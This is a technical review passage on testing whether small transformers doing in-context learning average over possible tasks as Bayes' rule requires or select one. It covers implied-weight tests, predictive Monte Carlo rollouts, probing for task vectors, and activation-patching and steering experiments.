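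Dalal and colleagues did not change their networks' internal state, so it is not known whether the networks hold a probability for each family or only a count of matching examples. Finding out would require examining and changing that state, as Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) did in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Their networks, which had only 4,051 parameters, predicted symbols that shared a hidden cause, and a direction in the residual stream tracked the evidence about that cause. When the researchers changed the internal state, the predictions for the related symbols shifted together as Bayes' rule requires.

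## Behavioural tests that separate averaging from selection

Two networks can have almost the same loss and still handle ambiguity differently, so a behavioural test has to look at individual ambiguous prompts. When the task mixture is known, an experimenter can build such prompts, calculate the exact posterior for each, and compare the network's output with what averaging and selection would give.

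### The implied weight

Suppose two procedures, A and B, predict f_A and f_B for the same query. If the network's output is a weighted average of the two, the weight on A is

(output − f_B) / (f_A − f_B)

The formula that Dalal and colleagues used for rotations is a special case. The test plots this implied weight against L, the exact log posterior odds in favour of A, with one point per prompt. The points fall on the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ) if the model averages, and on a step from 0 to 1 at L = 0 if it makes a hard selection. Converting the implied weight to log-odds turns the logistic curve into a straight line whose slope is the sharpness.

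Coins are convenient for this test. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, trained networks on flips of coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7, with both kinds equally common. Each head adds ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 to the log-odds of the 0.7 coin, and each tail subtracts ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so an experimenter can find ambiguous prompts by counting. These are the probabilities of heads that different predictors would give:

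| Heads, tails in prompt | Log-odds of the 0.7 coin | Averaging | Sharpness of 3 | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 | −2.13 | 0.253 | 0.201 | 0.2 |
| 4, 6 | −0.87 | 0.347 | 0.234 | 0.2 |
| 4, 5 | 0.11 | 0.463 | 0.490 | 0.7 |
| 5, 5 | 1.36 | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.7 |
| 6, 5 | 2.61 | 0.666 | 0.700 | 0.7 |

The nearly balanced prompt is best for detecting hard selection but poor for detecting a sharpness of 3, which shows up more clearly at log-odds around 1. About 7% of nine-flip training prompts contain exactly four heads, so a network is trained on many of them. Similar calculations work for many-sided dice and noisy regression, for which Yan and colleagues give the exact posteriors.

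Wenliang and colleagues used the coins to find the prompts that best steer a network towards a chosen task. The best prompt for the 0.7 coin contains only heads, because heads move the posterior fastest, even though this coin rarely produces long runs of heads. Test prompts should therefore be chosen by their log-odds rather than by how typical they are of a task.

When each family has many members, f_A and f_B must be recalculated for every prompt. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses a prior of several Gaussian clusters of tasks and shows that examples change both the clusters' weights and their centres. Suppose lines have slopes clustered around +1 or −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each cluster and a noise variance of 1. After five observations at x = 1 that average 0.5, the best estimates within the clusters are 0.72 and −0.17, and the Bayesian average predicts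 0.64. Calculating the weight on the +1 cluster from these estimates gives the correct value of 0.90. Using the original centres instead would give 0.82, and perfect averaging would look like a sharpness of 0.68.

Sometimes the weight can't be recovered. In the involution task, Dalal and colleagues calculated it only when the query was an earlier output, because an involution then allows just one answer. On a new input, both families spread their probability over overlapping sets of symbols.

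It also helps to check that the network can carry out both procedures on unambiguous prompts. On relabelled rotations, which the network had never learned to use, its implied posterior was off by 0.92 on average. On a plot, this error would make the network appear to always select the arbitrary rules.

### How noisy selection can look like averaging

A network that always commits to one task can look like a perfect Bayesian when prompts are grouped by log-odds and the mean weight of each group is plotted. Its implied weight is 0 or 1 on every prompt, but it may misjudge the log-odds by a different amount each time. If these errors follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1 (a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1.8), the network picks A on a fraction 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ) of the prompts with log-odds L, which is exactly the averaging curve.

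Plotting the mean weight against the number of examples is worse still, because it makes even noiseless selection look gradual. Prompts of the same length contain different amounts of evidence, so the network switches after fewer examples on some than on others.

The spread of the weights distinguishes averaging from noisy selection. At L = 0, an averaging network's weights cluster around 0.5, while a noisy selector's are all 0 or 1. Dalal and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the absolute error of the implied posterior, which would be 0.5 for any selector on such prompts. With coins, an experimenter can also shuffle the flips in a prompt, which leaves the exact posterior unchanged. Wenliang and colleagues note that standard neural networks are unlikely to ignore order completely, so the output may still change. An output that jumped between 0.2 and 0.7 from one shuffle to the next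 would be strong evidence of noisy selection.

A departure from the Bayesian average does not by itself show selection. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of four sizes on about 12,000 hidden Markov models built from shared parts. The networks matched the exact Bayesian prediction at the start of a sequence, diverged from it over the next few symbols, and moved back towards it as it became clear which hidden Markov model had generated the sequence. This temporary divergence appeared at every network size, and adding more short sequences to the training data did not remove it.

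Gagnon and colleagues suggest that tracking many plausible sources takes more computation than a network can do for one symbol. For smaller networks, they reduced the error by sampling up to 50 guesses about the source, making a prediction from each, and averaging the predictions. Their error measure, a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't show whether the networks put too much weight on one source or spread it too evenly. The implied weight does show this, because selection always moves the output towards the more probable task's prediction.

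### Changing how common each task is

The log posterior odds are the evidence from the prompt plus the log prior odds, which depend on how often each family appeared in training. To test whether a network uses both, an experimenter can train several copies with different family frequencies and plot the implied weight against the evidence alone. If A is nine times as common as B, the log prior odds are 2.2, so the whole curve should lie 2.2 units to the left of the curve for equal frequencies.

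Averaging and hard selection both predict this shift, so only the shape of the curve distinguishes them. The shift does rule out methods that ignore the prior, such as the validation mechanism that Bai and colleagues constructed, which selects the algorithm with the lowest held-out error. The size of the shift can also show where extra sharpness comes from. If a network squares the whole posterior, the midpoint of the curve still moves by 2.2, but if it doubles only the evidence, the midpoint moves by 1.1.

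Rotations make the test more direct because the first example gives no information about the family. If 90% of training sequences were rotations, a network that averages should give the rotation's symbol a probability of 0.907 after one example, compared with 0.533 when the families are equally common. A hard selector would give it a probability of 1. Dalal and colleagues include the frequency of rotations in their posterior formula but report results only for equal frequencies.

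Networks may learn rare families poorly, which could also move the curve. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a way to change the prior without retraining. Each training sequence contains several complete datasets, followed by a target dataset whose task comes from the same prior. The network learns to estimate the prior from the earlier datasets, so an experimenter can change the prior by replacing those datasets.

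The expected shift is then smaller, because a few datasets don't determine the prior exactly. If nine out of ten datasets clearly come from A, and all frequencies of A were equally likely in training, the best estimate of A's frequency is 10/12, so the log prior odds are 1.6 instead of 2.2.

Results on general language models are hard to interpret because the models' prior is unknown. Dalal and colleagues ran the involution test on five commercial models, and the average error in the implied posterior ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts specified only that the rule was one-to-one, not that half of the rules were involutions, so they gave the models no basis for using the prior used to compute the reference posterior. For some models, the researchers also had to estimate the output probabilities from 20 samples, which alone can produce errors of about 0.1.

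### Queries on which the procedures disagree

Calculating the implied weight involves dividing by f_A − f_B, so small output errors cause large errors in the weight when the two procedures nearly agree. In the earlier example with two ridge penalties, the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → −1 gives predictions of 4.95 and 4.0 at the query (3, 1), so an output error of 0.1 changes the implied weight by about 0.1. At (1, 2) both predictions are 0, so the weight cannot be calculated from the output.

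A query without its answer gives no evidence about the task, so the posterior does not depend on the query. An experimenter can therefore try many queries after one prompt and keep those where A and B disagree most, as long as the queries stay within the range of the training inputs. Every query should give the same weight. If the weights differ, the output is not a mixture of A and B.

A single intermediate output is weak evidence of averaging. An answer of 4.48 at (3, 1) could be an equal blend of the two ridge regressions or the output of one ridge regression with a penalty of 0.12. Across prompts, only the blend would shift between the two regressions as the posterior changes.

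#### Single numbers and full distributions

The interpretation also depends on the training loss. Aswadi and colleagues point out that squared-error training fits only the mean of the Bayesian predictive distribution. A network trained with log loss outputs a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the mean of that distribution can be misleading.

Suppose A predicts 3 and B predicts −3, both are equally probable, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A squared-error network that averages should output 0, although the true answer is very unlikely to be near 0. A log-loss network that averages should output a distribution with peaks at 3 and −3, and the probability in the upper peak is its weight on A. If it output a single peak at 0 instead, its mean would be right, but it would have averaged the two answers into one that neither task supports. A hard selector would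 output one peak, at 3 or −3.

It also helps here to use queries on which A and B disagree strongly, because two equal normal curves merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation is at least 1, for example, predictions of 1 and −1 would not produce two peaks.

### Switching the task mid-prompt

Another test switches the task partway through a prompt and counts how many examples the network needs to recover. The right number depends on whether the training sequences contained such switches.

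If the training sequences never switched coins partway through, a Bayesian predictor gives old and new flips equal weight. After 20 flips of the 0.2 coin, the log-odds of the 0.7 coin are typically −10.7. If the test sequence then switches to the 0.7 coin, each flip adds 0.58 on average, so the 0.7 coin becomes the more probable one only after about 18 flips. If the first run lasts 100 flips, this takes about 92.

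If the coin had a 1% chance of switching before every flip in training, the log-odds for the next flip could never fall below −4.6. Recovery would typically take about eight flips or fewer, however long the first run was. Slow recovery can therefore be correct Bayesian behaviour, and a network that recovers quickly without having seen switches in training departs from the Bayesian prediction.

Averaging and selection cross over at the same point in both cases. The length of the recovery shows how a network accumulates evidence. A tester can tell whether the network averages or selects from the shape of the change on individual prompts.

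#### Networks trained without switches

Feder and Urbanke's Markov-chain transformer recovered about as slowly as the Bayesian predictor and matched its loss through the initial jump and the decline. The researchers also compared replacing both of the source's independent chains with replacing only one. Replacing both adds exactly twice as much loss for a Bayesian predictor, because it treats the chains separately. This doubling tests whether a network keeps the chains separate, but any predictor that does so would pass.

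In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied switches between linear and quadratic functions with two inputs. They trained networks on sequences without switches, then tested them on up to 20 examples from one family followed by up to 20 from the other, with 1,000 trials for each combination. More examples from the first family made predictions on the second worse. Each additional example from the second family helped, but less than the one before. They call this context stickiness and describe it as interference. They report error curves rather than a recovery length.

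When a prompt switched from linear to quadratic examples, a network's recovery depended on the order of its training. A network trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. A network trained on both types of function in random order recovered least, and after a long run of linear examples, extra quadratic examples barely improved its predictions.

Rød and colleagues did not compare the networks with a Bayesian predictor, so it is unclear how much of the stickiness was a mistake. The functions had no noise, so after three linear examples and one quadratic example, no function from either family fits the prompt and Bayes' rule gives no answer. A predictor that allows for a little noise tends to favour the family that fits more of the examples, and recovery takes about as many examples as the first run contained. Even then, the old examples distort the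 best-fitting quadratic function.

Random training is closest to the usual task mixture, and the slow recovery it produces is roughly what we would see from a predictor that assumes one function per prompt. The fast recovery after sequential training may partly reflect forgetting. The sequentially trained network predicted linear functions much worse after a switch in the other direction, which Rød and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during later training.

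#### Networks trained with switches

Networks can learn to account for switches in the data source. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sources that changed at hidden times. The networks closely approximated the known Bayes-optimal predictors.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on regression sequences of 30 examples in which the weight vector changed once, between the 10th and 20th examples, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with the change at example 12. The Bayesian predictor for this task averages the predictions for all possible change points, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A transformer whose only information about the change point was its possible range closely matched this predictor.

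Every network's error jumped at the change. A network that received a signal just afterwards made one very bad prediction and then did as well as a network that was given the time of the change in advance. Without a signal, recovery took several more examples, though Dudley and colleagues don't give an exact number. The uninformed networks were also less accurate before the change, because they had to allow for the possibility that the change had already happened.

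When the second weight vector was close to the negative of the first, the network that had information about when the weights changed recovered by using the old examples to estimate the new weights instead of discarding them. Its predictions again came close to the Bayesian prediction.

These results favour averaging over change points, but they are mean errors over thousands of sequences, and there was no hard-selection baseline. Plotting the implied weights for single sequences would be a stronger test.

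### Predictive Monte Carlo

Comparing predictions has a more basic limit, because different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two regression weights and a single observation, an output of 1 at the input (1, 1). They compare a normal prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which makes it likely that a weight is close to zero. Both priors give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5) and therefore a mean prediction of 0 at the query (1, −1). But the distribution of possible outputs has one peak around 0 under the normal prior and two peaks under the spike-and-slab prior, because probably only one of the weights is far from zero.

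In this case, the full output distribution would reveal the difference, but it doesn't always. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.463 may be dividing its probability between coin biases of 0.2 and 0.7, or assigning all of it to a bias of 0.463.

Predictive Monte Carlo distinguishes these cases by letting the network continue the prompt:

1. Sample the next symbol from the network's output distribution, add it to the prompt, and repeat this many times. The result is called a rollout.
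2. Estimate the task from the completed sequence, for instance by the share of heads.
3. Start again from the same prompt and collect estimates from many rollouts.

Estimates from long rollouts approximate the network's implicit posterior over tasks, or its implicit prior if the prompt is empty, because the network conditions on its own samples as further evidence. After four heads and five tails, each long rollout from an averaging network settles near 20% or 70% heads, with 53% of rollouts settling near 70%. If the network instead assigned all its probability to a bias of 0.463, every rollout would settle near 46%.

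Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer trained on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. Given 5 heads and 27 tails, 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each closely reproduced the exact posterior. They then trained networks on short lists of tasks from three families and compared the recovered posteriors with those of the memorising and generalising predictors:

| Task family | Tasks on the list | Posterior matched on familiar tasks | Posterior matched on new tasks | Sampled steps per prompt |
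|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 8 inputs | 8 | Memorising | Neither | 5,600 |
| Draws from an urn, 12 colours | 8 | Memorising | Memorising | 23,900 |
| Markov chains, 10 states | 4 | Memorising, less closely | Memorising, less closely | 51,200 |

With longer lists, the posteriors recovered from the rollouts moved towards the generalising posterior in all three families. For the urns, the researchers did not see this change when they compared only predictions on the same 16-draw prompts.

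The regression result on new tasks may arise because the network's posterior matches neither predictor, or because its rollouts do not represent a posterior at all. Rollouts do represent one if the network's predictions form a martingale, meaning that when the network samples the next symbol from its own output, its prediction afterwards equals, on average, its prediction now. Weaker conditions can also suffice, but Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of them for their networks.

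The martingale condition distinguishes averaging from selection. After four heads and five tails, an averaging network gives heads a probability of 0.463. Another head would raise this to 0.598 and another tail would lower it to 0.347, so the expected next prediction is 0.463 × 0.598 + 0.537 × 0.347, which is also 0.463. After the same flips, a hard selector gives heads a probability of 0.7, which would stay at 0.7 after another head and drop to 0.2 after another tail. Its expected next prediction is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, below its current prediction of 0.7.

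This check needs no exact posterior, so it also works when the training mixture is unknown. But other errors can also break the condition. Aswadi and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the condition failed for the in-context predictions of large language models and for TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. Those failures alone do not show that either kind of model selects a single task.

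## Reading the inferred task from hidden states

A network's predictions can match the Bayesian average without the network representing a posterior internally. To find out what the hidden states encode, researchers train probes, small models that predict a quantity from those states. Probe results may support three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before: that the task's identity is decodable, that the decoded quantity is graded, or that it equals the posterior.

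Suppose each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7. If a probe can identify the coin after 100 flips, the hidden state contains the task's identity. If the probe gives intermediate readings after a few flips, the quantity it reads is graded. To show that the network holds the posterior, the probe must recover the probability that the coin is the 0.7 one, which is 0.29 after four heads and six tails, 0.53 after four and five, and 0.80 after five and five. The share of heads is also graded, but it is one half after both ten and a hundred balanced flips, while the posterior rises from 0.80 to almost exactly 1.

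### Task vectors as average hidden states

Yan and colleagues looked for the posterior in transformers each trained on only three tasks, for which they could calculate it exactly. The tasks were three biased six-sided dice, three noisy linear regressions with six inputs, or three Markov chains with six states. The transformers had six layers for dice and chains and 16 for regression.

At a given layer, they define the task vector of task k as

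θ_k = (mean hidden state on long prompts from task k) − (mean hidden state on long prompts from all tasks)

Averaging removes the details of individual prompts. The definition uses the limit of infinitely long prompts, which the researchers approximated with 15 to 30 positions near the end of each sequence. A linear regression of hidden states on task labels gives the same vectors, so the method is a simple kind of probe.

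The three vectors sum to zero and form a triangle around the origin. A hidden state with no information about the task would lie at the centre, and one that gave two tasks equal weight would lie halfway along a side. Yan and colleagues tested four properties of this geometry:

1. Stability: after a long prompt, the task and the current symbol together determine the hidden state, and other details of the prompt no longer matter.
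2. Additivity: the hidden state is the sum of an overall mean, a task vector and a vector for the current symbol.
3. Interpolation: after a shorter prompt, a weighted average of the task vectors takes the place of the single task vector. The weights are never negative and sum to one.
4. Posterior alignment: these weights equal the posterior probabilities.

For stability, they measured how much hidden states still varied when the task and the current symbol were the same. For additivity, they measured how much of the explained variation came from particular combinations of task and symbol, beyond the separate effect of each. In regression, where inputs are continuous, they used linear fits instead of groups. These are the ranges across the layers they reported, at the end of the sequence:

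| | Dice | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained by task and current input | 0.4–2.5% | 4.0–8.4% | 0.5–7.1% |
| Explained variance due to task–input combinations | 0.3–1.3% | under 0.1% to 11.7% | under 0.1% to 51.2% |

Stability therefore holds well in every layer, while additivity fails in the last layers of the Markov-chain network. Interpolation fits closely in most layers, with an R² (the share of variance explained) near 1, but it fits less well in late layers and at early positions. Most of the ambiguous prompts occur at early positions, so the triangle is least accurate where averaging and selection differ most.

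### Comparing the weights with the posterior

In the fourth layer of the Markov-chain network, the weights explained 98% of the variance in the exact posterior, and the task with the largest weight was always the most probable one. When Yan and colleagues replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length, the weights explained 16% of the variance, and the task with the largest weight was the most probable one 72% of the time. Yan and colleagues also recovered nearly identical task vectors without labels, by clustering the hidden states after accounting for the current symbol. The weights computed from these vectors agreed with the posterior as well as the original weights did.

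These scores are weaker evidence for a graded variable than they appear. Random six-state chains are easy to tell apart because each transition adds about 0.8 on average to the log-odds against a wrong chain. The sequences are almost 200 symbols long, but the posterior probability of the right chain is typically near 0.99 after six transitions. If the test positions were spread evenly along the sequence, a hidden state that recorded only the most probable chain would also explain roughly 99% of the variance in the posterior.

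The remedy is to look at short prompts. Yan and colleagues plotted the weights at each position for all three kinds of task and found that they closely followed the posterior as examples accumulated. The plots include the 10th to 90th percentile range, which is useful because averaging over prompts can make a discrete variable look graded, as in the behavioural tests. Some of the group's other plots trace paths across the triangle, but these average over 64 sequences and so can't rule this out.

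The researchers also fixed the task vectors on long prompts and then used them to read short ones, without fitting anything to the posterior. An ordinary classifier trained only on prompts that make the task clear can separate the tasks perfectly, and further training can keep increasing its weights. Its output may then jump from near 0 to near 1 even when the underlying variable changes gradually. Plotting the classifier's raw score on individual ambiguous prompts against the exact log-odds is safer. The points form a continuous curve if the variable is graded and separate clusters if it is discrete.

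### Posterior or raw counts

Even a probe that outputs the right probabilities may be doing the inference itself. With h heads and t tails, the log-odds of the 0.7 coin are 1.25h − 0.98t. If the network only counts heads and tails, a logistic probe could still learn these two coefficients and output the exact posterior. The same is true for dice and Markov chains, because the log-likelihood of each task is a weighted sum of counts. So even a linear classifier can cause this problem, and a larger probe could carry out more of the calculation.

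Yan and colleagues' method largely avoids this. Before a final step that removes negative values, their weights are linear functions of the hidden state, whereas the posterior is an S-shaped function of the counts. If the hidden state contained only counts, the weights would grow in proportion to prompt length. If it contained only frequencies, the weights' average would be at the correct corner of the triangle from the start. The weights followed the posterior instead, even without the final step, which suggests that the network had already computed the nonlinear part.

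Gibson and colleagues dealt with the problem by using comparison vectors. In their circuit for a memorised list of K Markov chains, the task vector is approximately an average over neighbouring pairs of states:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

Here λ turns each pair into a vector. It has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear function of the two states would preserve how often each state occurs but lose which states follow which.

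During training, the information φ carries about the chain's identity grew towards log₂ K bits, the maximum for K equally likely chains (5 bits for 32 chains). Gibson and colleagues estimated this information for sequences of 128 symbols by approximating the distribution of φ for each chain as normal. This growth means that φ comes to identify the chain on long prompts. But raw transition counts would identify it too, so the group also tested whether φ encodes the chain's identity or the counts.

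They trained one linear decoder to predict the chain from φ and another to predict the transition statistics of the sequence. The second decoder used sequences from new chains, so it couldn't get the statistics by recognising a memorised chain. They then built comparison vectors by training a simplified version of the circuit directly for each goal. A score of 0 means φ serves a goal as well as vectors trained for that goal, and a score of 1 means it does only as well as vectors trained for the other goal.

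The decoder for transition statistics scored above 1 at every network width and number of chains tested. The decoder for chain identity scored below 1 unless there were too many chains for the network's width. Gibson and colleagues concluded that φ represents the posterior over chains rather than the transition statistics.

The comparison controls well for what a decoder can calculate on its own, since the decoder has the same chance to do so with the comparison vectors. It is less conclusive about the posterior, because the decoder was trained to predict the true chains rather than their posterior probabilities. Its score was also averaged over all positions, including the majority where there is little doubt about the chain.

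Prompt length is also a problem, because a short prompt and a longer one with the same transition frequencies have the same average over pairs, even though the longer one has a much more lopsided posterior. If the formula for φ is accurate, later layers can recover the posterior only by combining φ with information about the prompt's length. Comparing the decoded probabilities with the exact posterior at each prompt length would test this.

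### Late layers, longer histories and brackets

The triangle describes a network's middle layers better than its last ones. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, interpolation explained only 60% and 52% of the variance late in the sequence. To find out why, Yan and colleagues modelled the hidden state using the task label, the current symbol and the network's own output scores. They then calculated how much each factor explained of the variance left over by the other two.

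This share rose for the output scores from 4–5% in the first two layers to 86% in the last. The share for the task label peaked at about 70% in the third and fourth layers and fell to 42% in the last. Including the output scores accounted for almost all of the apparent interaction between task and symbol. This makes sense because the next-state probabilities depend jointly on the task and the current state, so a layer that mostly contains the prediction can't be a simple sum of a task part and a state part.

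The weights followed the posterior even more closely in the last layers, but this adds little to a behavioural test, because an experimenter can already work out the implied posterior from the network's predictions. A match in the middle layers is more informative about how the network arrives at those predictions.

Grouping hidden states too coarsely can also make a task vector seem to disappear. When the next symbol depended on the previous five, grouping them by task and current symbol left 77% of the variance unexplained, while grouping them by task and the last five symbols left 2%. The weights matched the posterior about equally well for chains that depend on one, two or three previous symbols.

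The picture failed for a language of balanced brackets, where the network reached near-optimal loss without compressing the prompt into a compact summary. Each sequence contained a hidden string of 20 brackets, one of 16,796 possibilities, scattered among random background symbols. If all the strings are equally likely, the best prediction for the next bracket depends only on how many brackets have appeared and how many are still open. Yet the number of open brackets left between 58% and 84% of the hidden-state variance unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full list of brackets so far left only 2–4% unexplained.

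### When no single vector carries the task

Whether a task vector forms can depend on small details such as the format of the prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers on linear regressions with six inputs. They tested for a task vector by copying a hidden state from a prompt with examples into one without any. With the copied state, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions, but the network did better when it had the examples. The hidden states of different tasks formed clusters that overlapped considerably.

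When Yang and colleagues placed a separator token between each input and its output, they found no evidence of a task vector. In deeper networks, the task information was less distinct and seemed to be spread over several layers. They suggest that a deeper network may be able to approximate the least-squares answer directly, so it has less need to store the task. They obtained much clearer task vectors by adding a training loss that rewarded correct predictions from the copied state alone. Failing to find a task vector is therefore not evidence that a network cannot infer the task.

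*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) suggests that the ability to use a representation of the task develops alongside the representation. When a transformer was trained on a mixture of four kinds of sparse regression, the loss on one kind dropped abruptly, while the loss on the other three fell in two smaller steps, although all four were equally complex. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network encodes the tasks separately and applies a different decoding procedure to each. Loss curves are only indirect evidence for this.

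A single vector may also be unable to convey some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one extra example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. They prove that such vectors can arise at the separator tokens in simplified transformers with linear attention, whereas Yang and colleagues found none there in GPT-2 networks. The difference may be due to the theory allowing attention in both directions, which GPT-2 networks do not.

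With a single example (x, y), one step of gradient descent from zero gives a rule that predicts a multiple of y for every query. Such a rule can't swap two symbols, which requires two different outputs. Dong and colleagues found that task vectors in language models fail on such reversible mappings.

This limit does not affect a network that has memorised three chains. Its task vector only needs to indicate which chain is active, because the weights supply the transition probabilities. Describing a new chain takes many more dimensions. In a simplified model of their circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that a single vector needed on the order of 100 dimensions to carry the full transition table of a ten-state chain, about one for each pair of states.

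Other task families fall between these cases because their members differ in only a few respects. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, analyse regressions whose weight vectors all lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They write w = Uβ, where the columns of U span the subspace and β gives the task's coordinates within it. If Z contains the inputs projected onto the subspace and σ² is the noise variance, the posterior over β is normal with

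covariance Σ = (I + ZᵀZ/σ²)⁻¹ and mean μ = ΣZᵀy/σ²

One could probe for these few coordinates instead of the full weight vector. But data from enough different tasks determine the subspace, not its axes. Any rotation of the coordinates describes the tasks equally well, so an individual direction found by a probe may not mean anything on its own.

Decoding the mean μ alone would not show that a network represents this posterior, because the mean equals a ridge regression estimate, which a network can calculate without representing the estimate's uncertainty. A probe for the full posterior would also have to recover Σ, which shrinks as informative examples arrive. Tang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B for low-dimensional task information by patching its activations.

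### Information the network does not use

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that linear probes test whether a hidden state contains information, regardless of whether the model uses it for prediction. Yan and colleagues found a clear example of this difference in a transformer they trained on three common Markov chains and 1,024 rare ones. When they gave it sequences from new chains, its predictions relied on transition statistics from the prompt.

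The researchers used linear regression to find the hidden-state directions that carried those statistics. In the third layer, these directions lay almost entirely within the plane of the three common task vectors, with an overlap of 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched for the directions that mattered most for the loss on new chains and found that these had an overlap of only 0.004 with the plane, no more than random directions would have.

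A probe at that layer would therefore have pointed to the wrong part of the hidden state. According to Yan and colleagues, the plane records which common chains a new chain resembles. This resemblance correlates with the transition statistics, so a probe can decode the statistics from the plane even though the predictions on new chains depend mainly on something else.

A decodable posterior may also be a by-product that the network doesn't use to make its predictions. To test this, researchers can change the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. In the networks with three tasks, moving the hidden state to another point in the triangle shifted the outputs towards the corresponding mixture.

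## Changing the inferred task by patching activations

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information that a probe can read. An experimenter runs the network on two prompts, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as expected. In a variant called steering, the experimenter replaces the activation with a chosen value instead of a copied one.

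### The encode-average-decode circuit

Before patching anything, Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in their two-layer transformers, which predict ten-state Markov chains. They recorded the vector that each part of the network sends to each later part. They then replaced these vectors one at a time with their average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the prediction changed. In networks that had memorised a list of K chains, the important connections formed an encode-average-decode circuit:

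1. Encode: the first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. Average: the second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors into the task vector φ.
3. Decode: the second MLP combines φ with the current state and produces the probabilities of the next state.

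The second MLP also receives the first MLP's output at the current position, but this reflects only the last two states and carries little information about the chain. The average φ is much more informative because it becomes more stable as the sequence gets longer.

Networks that estimate transitions from the prompt use an induction head instead. Their second attention layer averages only the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, so its output is already an estimate of the next-state probabilities, for that state only. Which circuit a network ends up with depends on the number of chains and the length of training.

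The two circuits should therefore respond differently to the same patch. Suppose sequence A ends in state 7 and sequence B in state 3, and an experimenter copies the second attention layer's output from B into A. A network with the memorising circuit should predict what follows state 7 in B's chain, while one with an induction head should predict what follows state 3, because the copied vector contains that answer.

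### Swapping the task vector

Gibson and colleagues made this swap in a network trained on 128 chains, overwriting the second attention layer's output at every position. They compared the network's predictions with those of ideal predictors that took the posterior from one sequence and the current state from the same or the other sequence. After the swap, the network behaved like the predictor that takes the posterior from B and the current state from A. B's task vector made the network apply B's transition matrix to A's current state.

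The swap also worked in networks at an earlier stage of memorisation, which recognise a chain only by how often each state occurs. In these networks, the first attention layer produces the task vector, so the researchers replaced that layer's output.

These results show that the decoder gets the chain from φ, but they don't show whether it averages over chains or selects one. About 20 transitions are usually enough to tell the right chain from the other 127, and the sequences were up to 256 states long, so averaging and selecting give almost the same prediction at most positions. The similarity score is an average over all positions, so the few ambiguous positions at the start had little effect on it.

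An intermediate task vector would show whether the decoder averages over the chains or selects the most probable one. Suppose three chains give probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 that state 4 comes next. If an experimenter sets the weights on the chains to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a decoder that averages should give state 4 a probability of 0.35, while one that selects the most probable chain should give it 0.5. Gibson and colleagues swapped only whole task vectors.

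### Steering to a mixture of tasks

Yan and colleagues did set intermediate values, in their transformers trained on three tasks. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced each hidden state h with

h′ = μ + Σ_k a_k θ_k + (the part of h − μ outside the triangle's plane)

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors at the triangle's corners, μ is the mean hidden state at that position, and the weights a_k are random non-negative numbers that sum to one. The edit moves the hidden state to a random point in the triangle and changes nothing else, including information about the current symbol. The later layers then run as usual. If they average the three tasks' predictions, the output should be the mixture of those predictions with weights a_k.

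Steering moved the outputs much closer to this mixture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from it fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The regression result is the roughest of the three, since an error of 1.1 is large relative to a typical output size of about 2.5.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues calculated the error of an ideal hard selector, which predicts as if the task with the largest weight were certain. Its error was small near the corners of the triangle, where one task dominates, and grew towards the middle. The steered network's error stayed low throughout.

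#### Moving the corners

Perhaps any movement within the triangle's plane would have improved the match. To check this, the researchers repeated the Markov-chain experiment with the corners in the wrong places:

| Edit to the hidden state | Divergence from the intended mixture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Mixture, correct corners | 0.062 |
| Mixture, triangle rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Mixture, triangle rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
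| Mixture, two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| Mixture, all three corners reassigned | 0.198 |
| Most probable task's corner only | 0.092 |

The error grows as the corners move away from their proper tasks, so the individual corners matter as well as the plane. Task vectors found by clustering, without task labels, worked as well as the originals (0.063). Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect (0.223).

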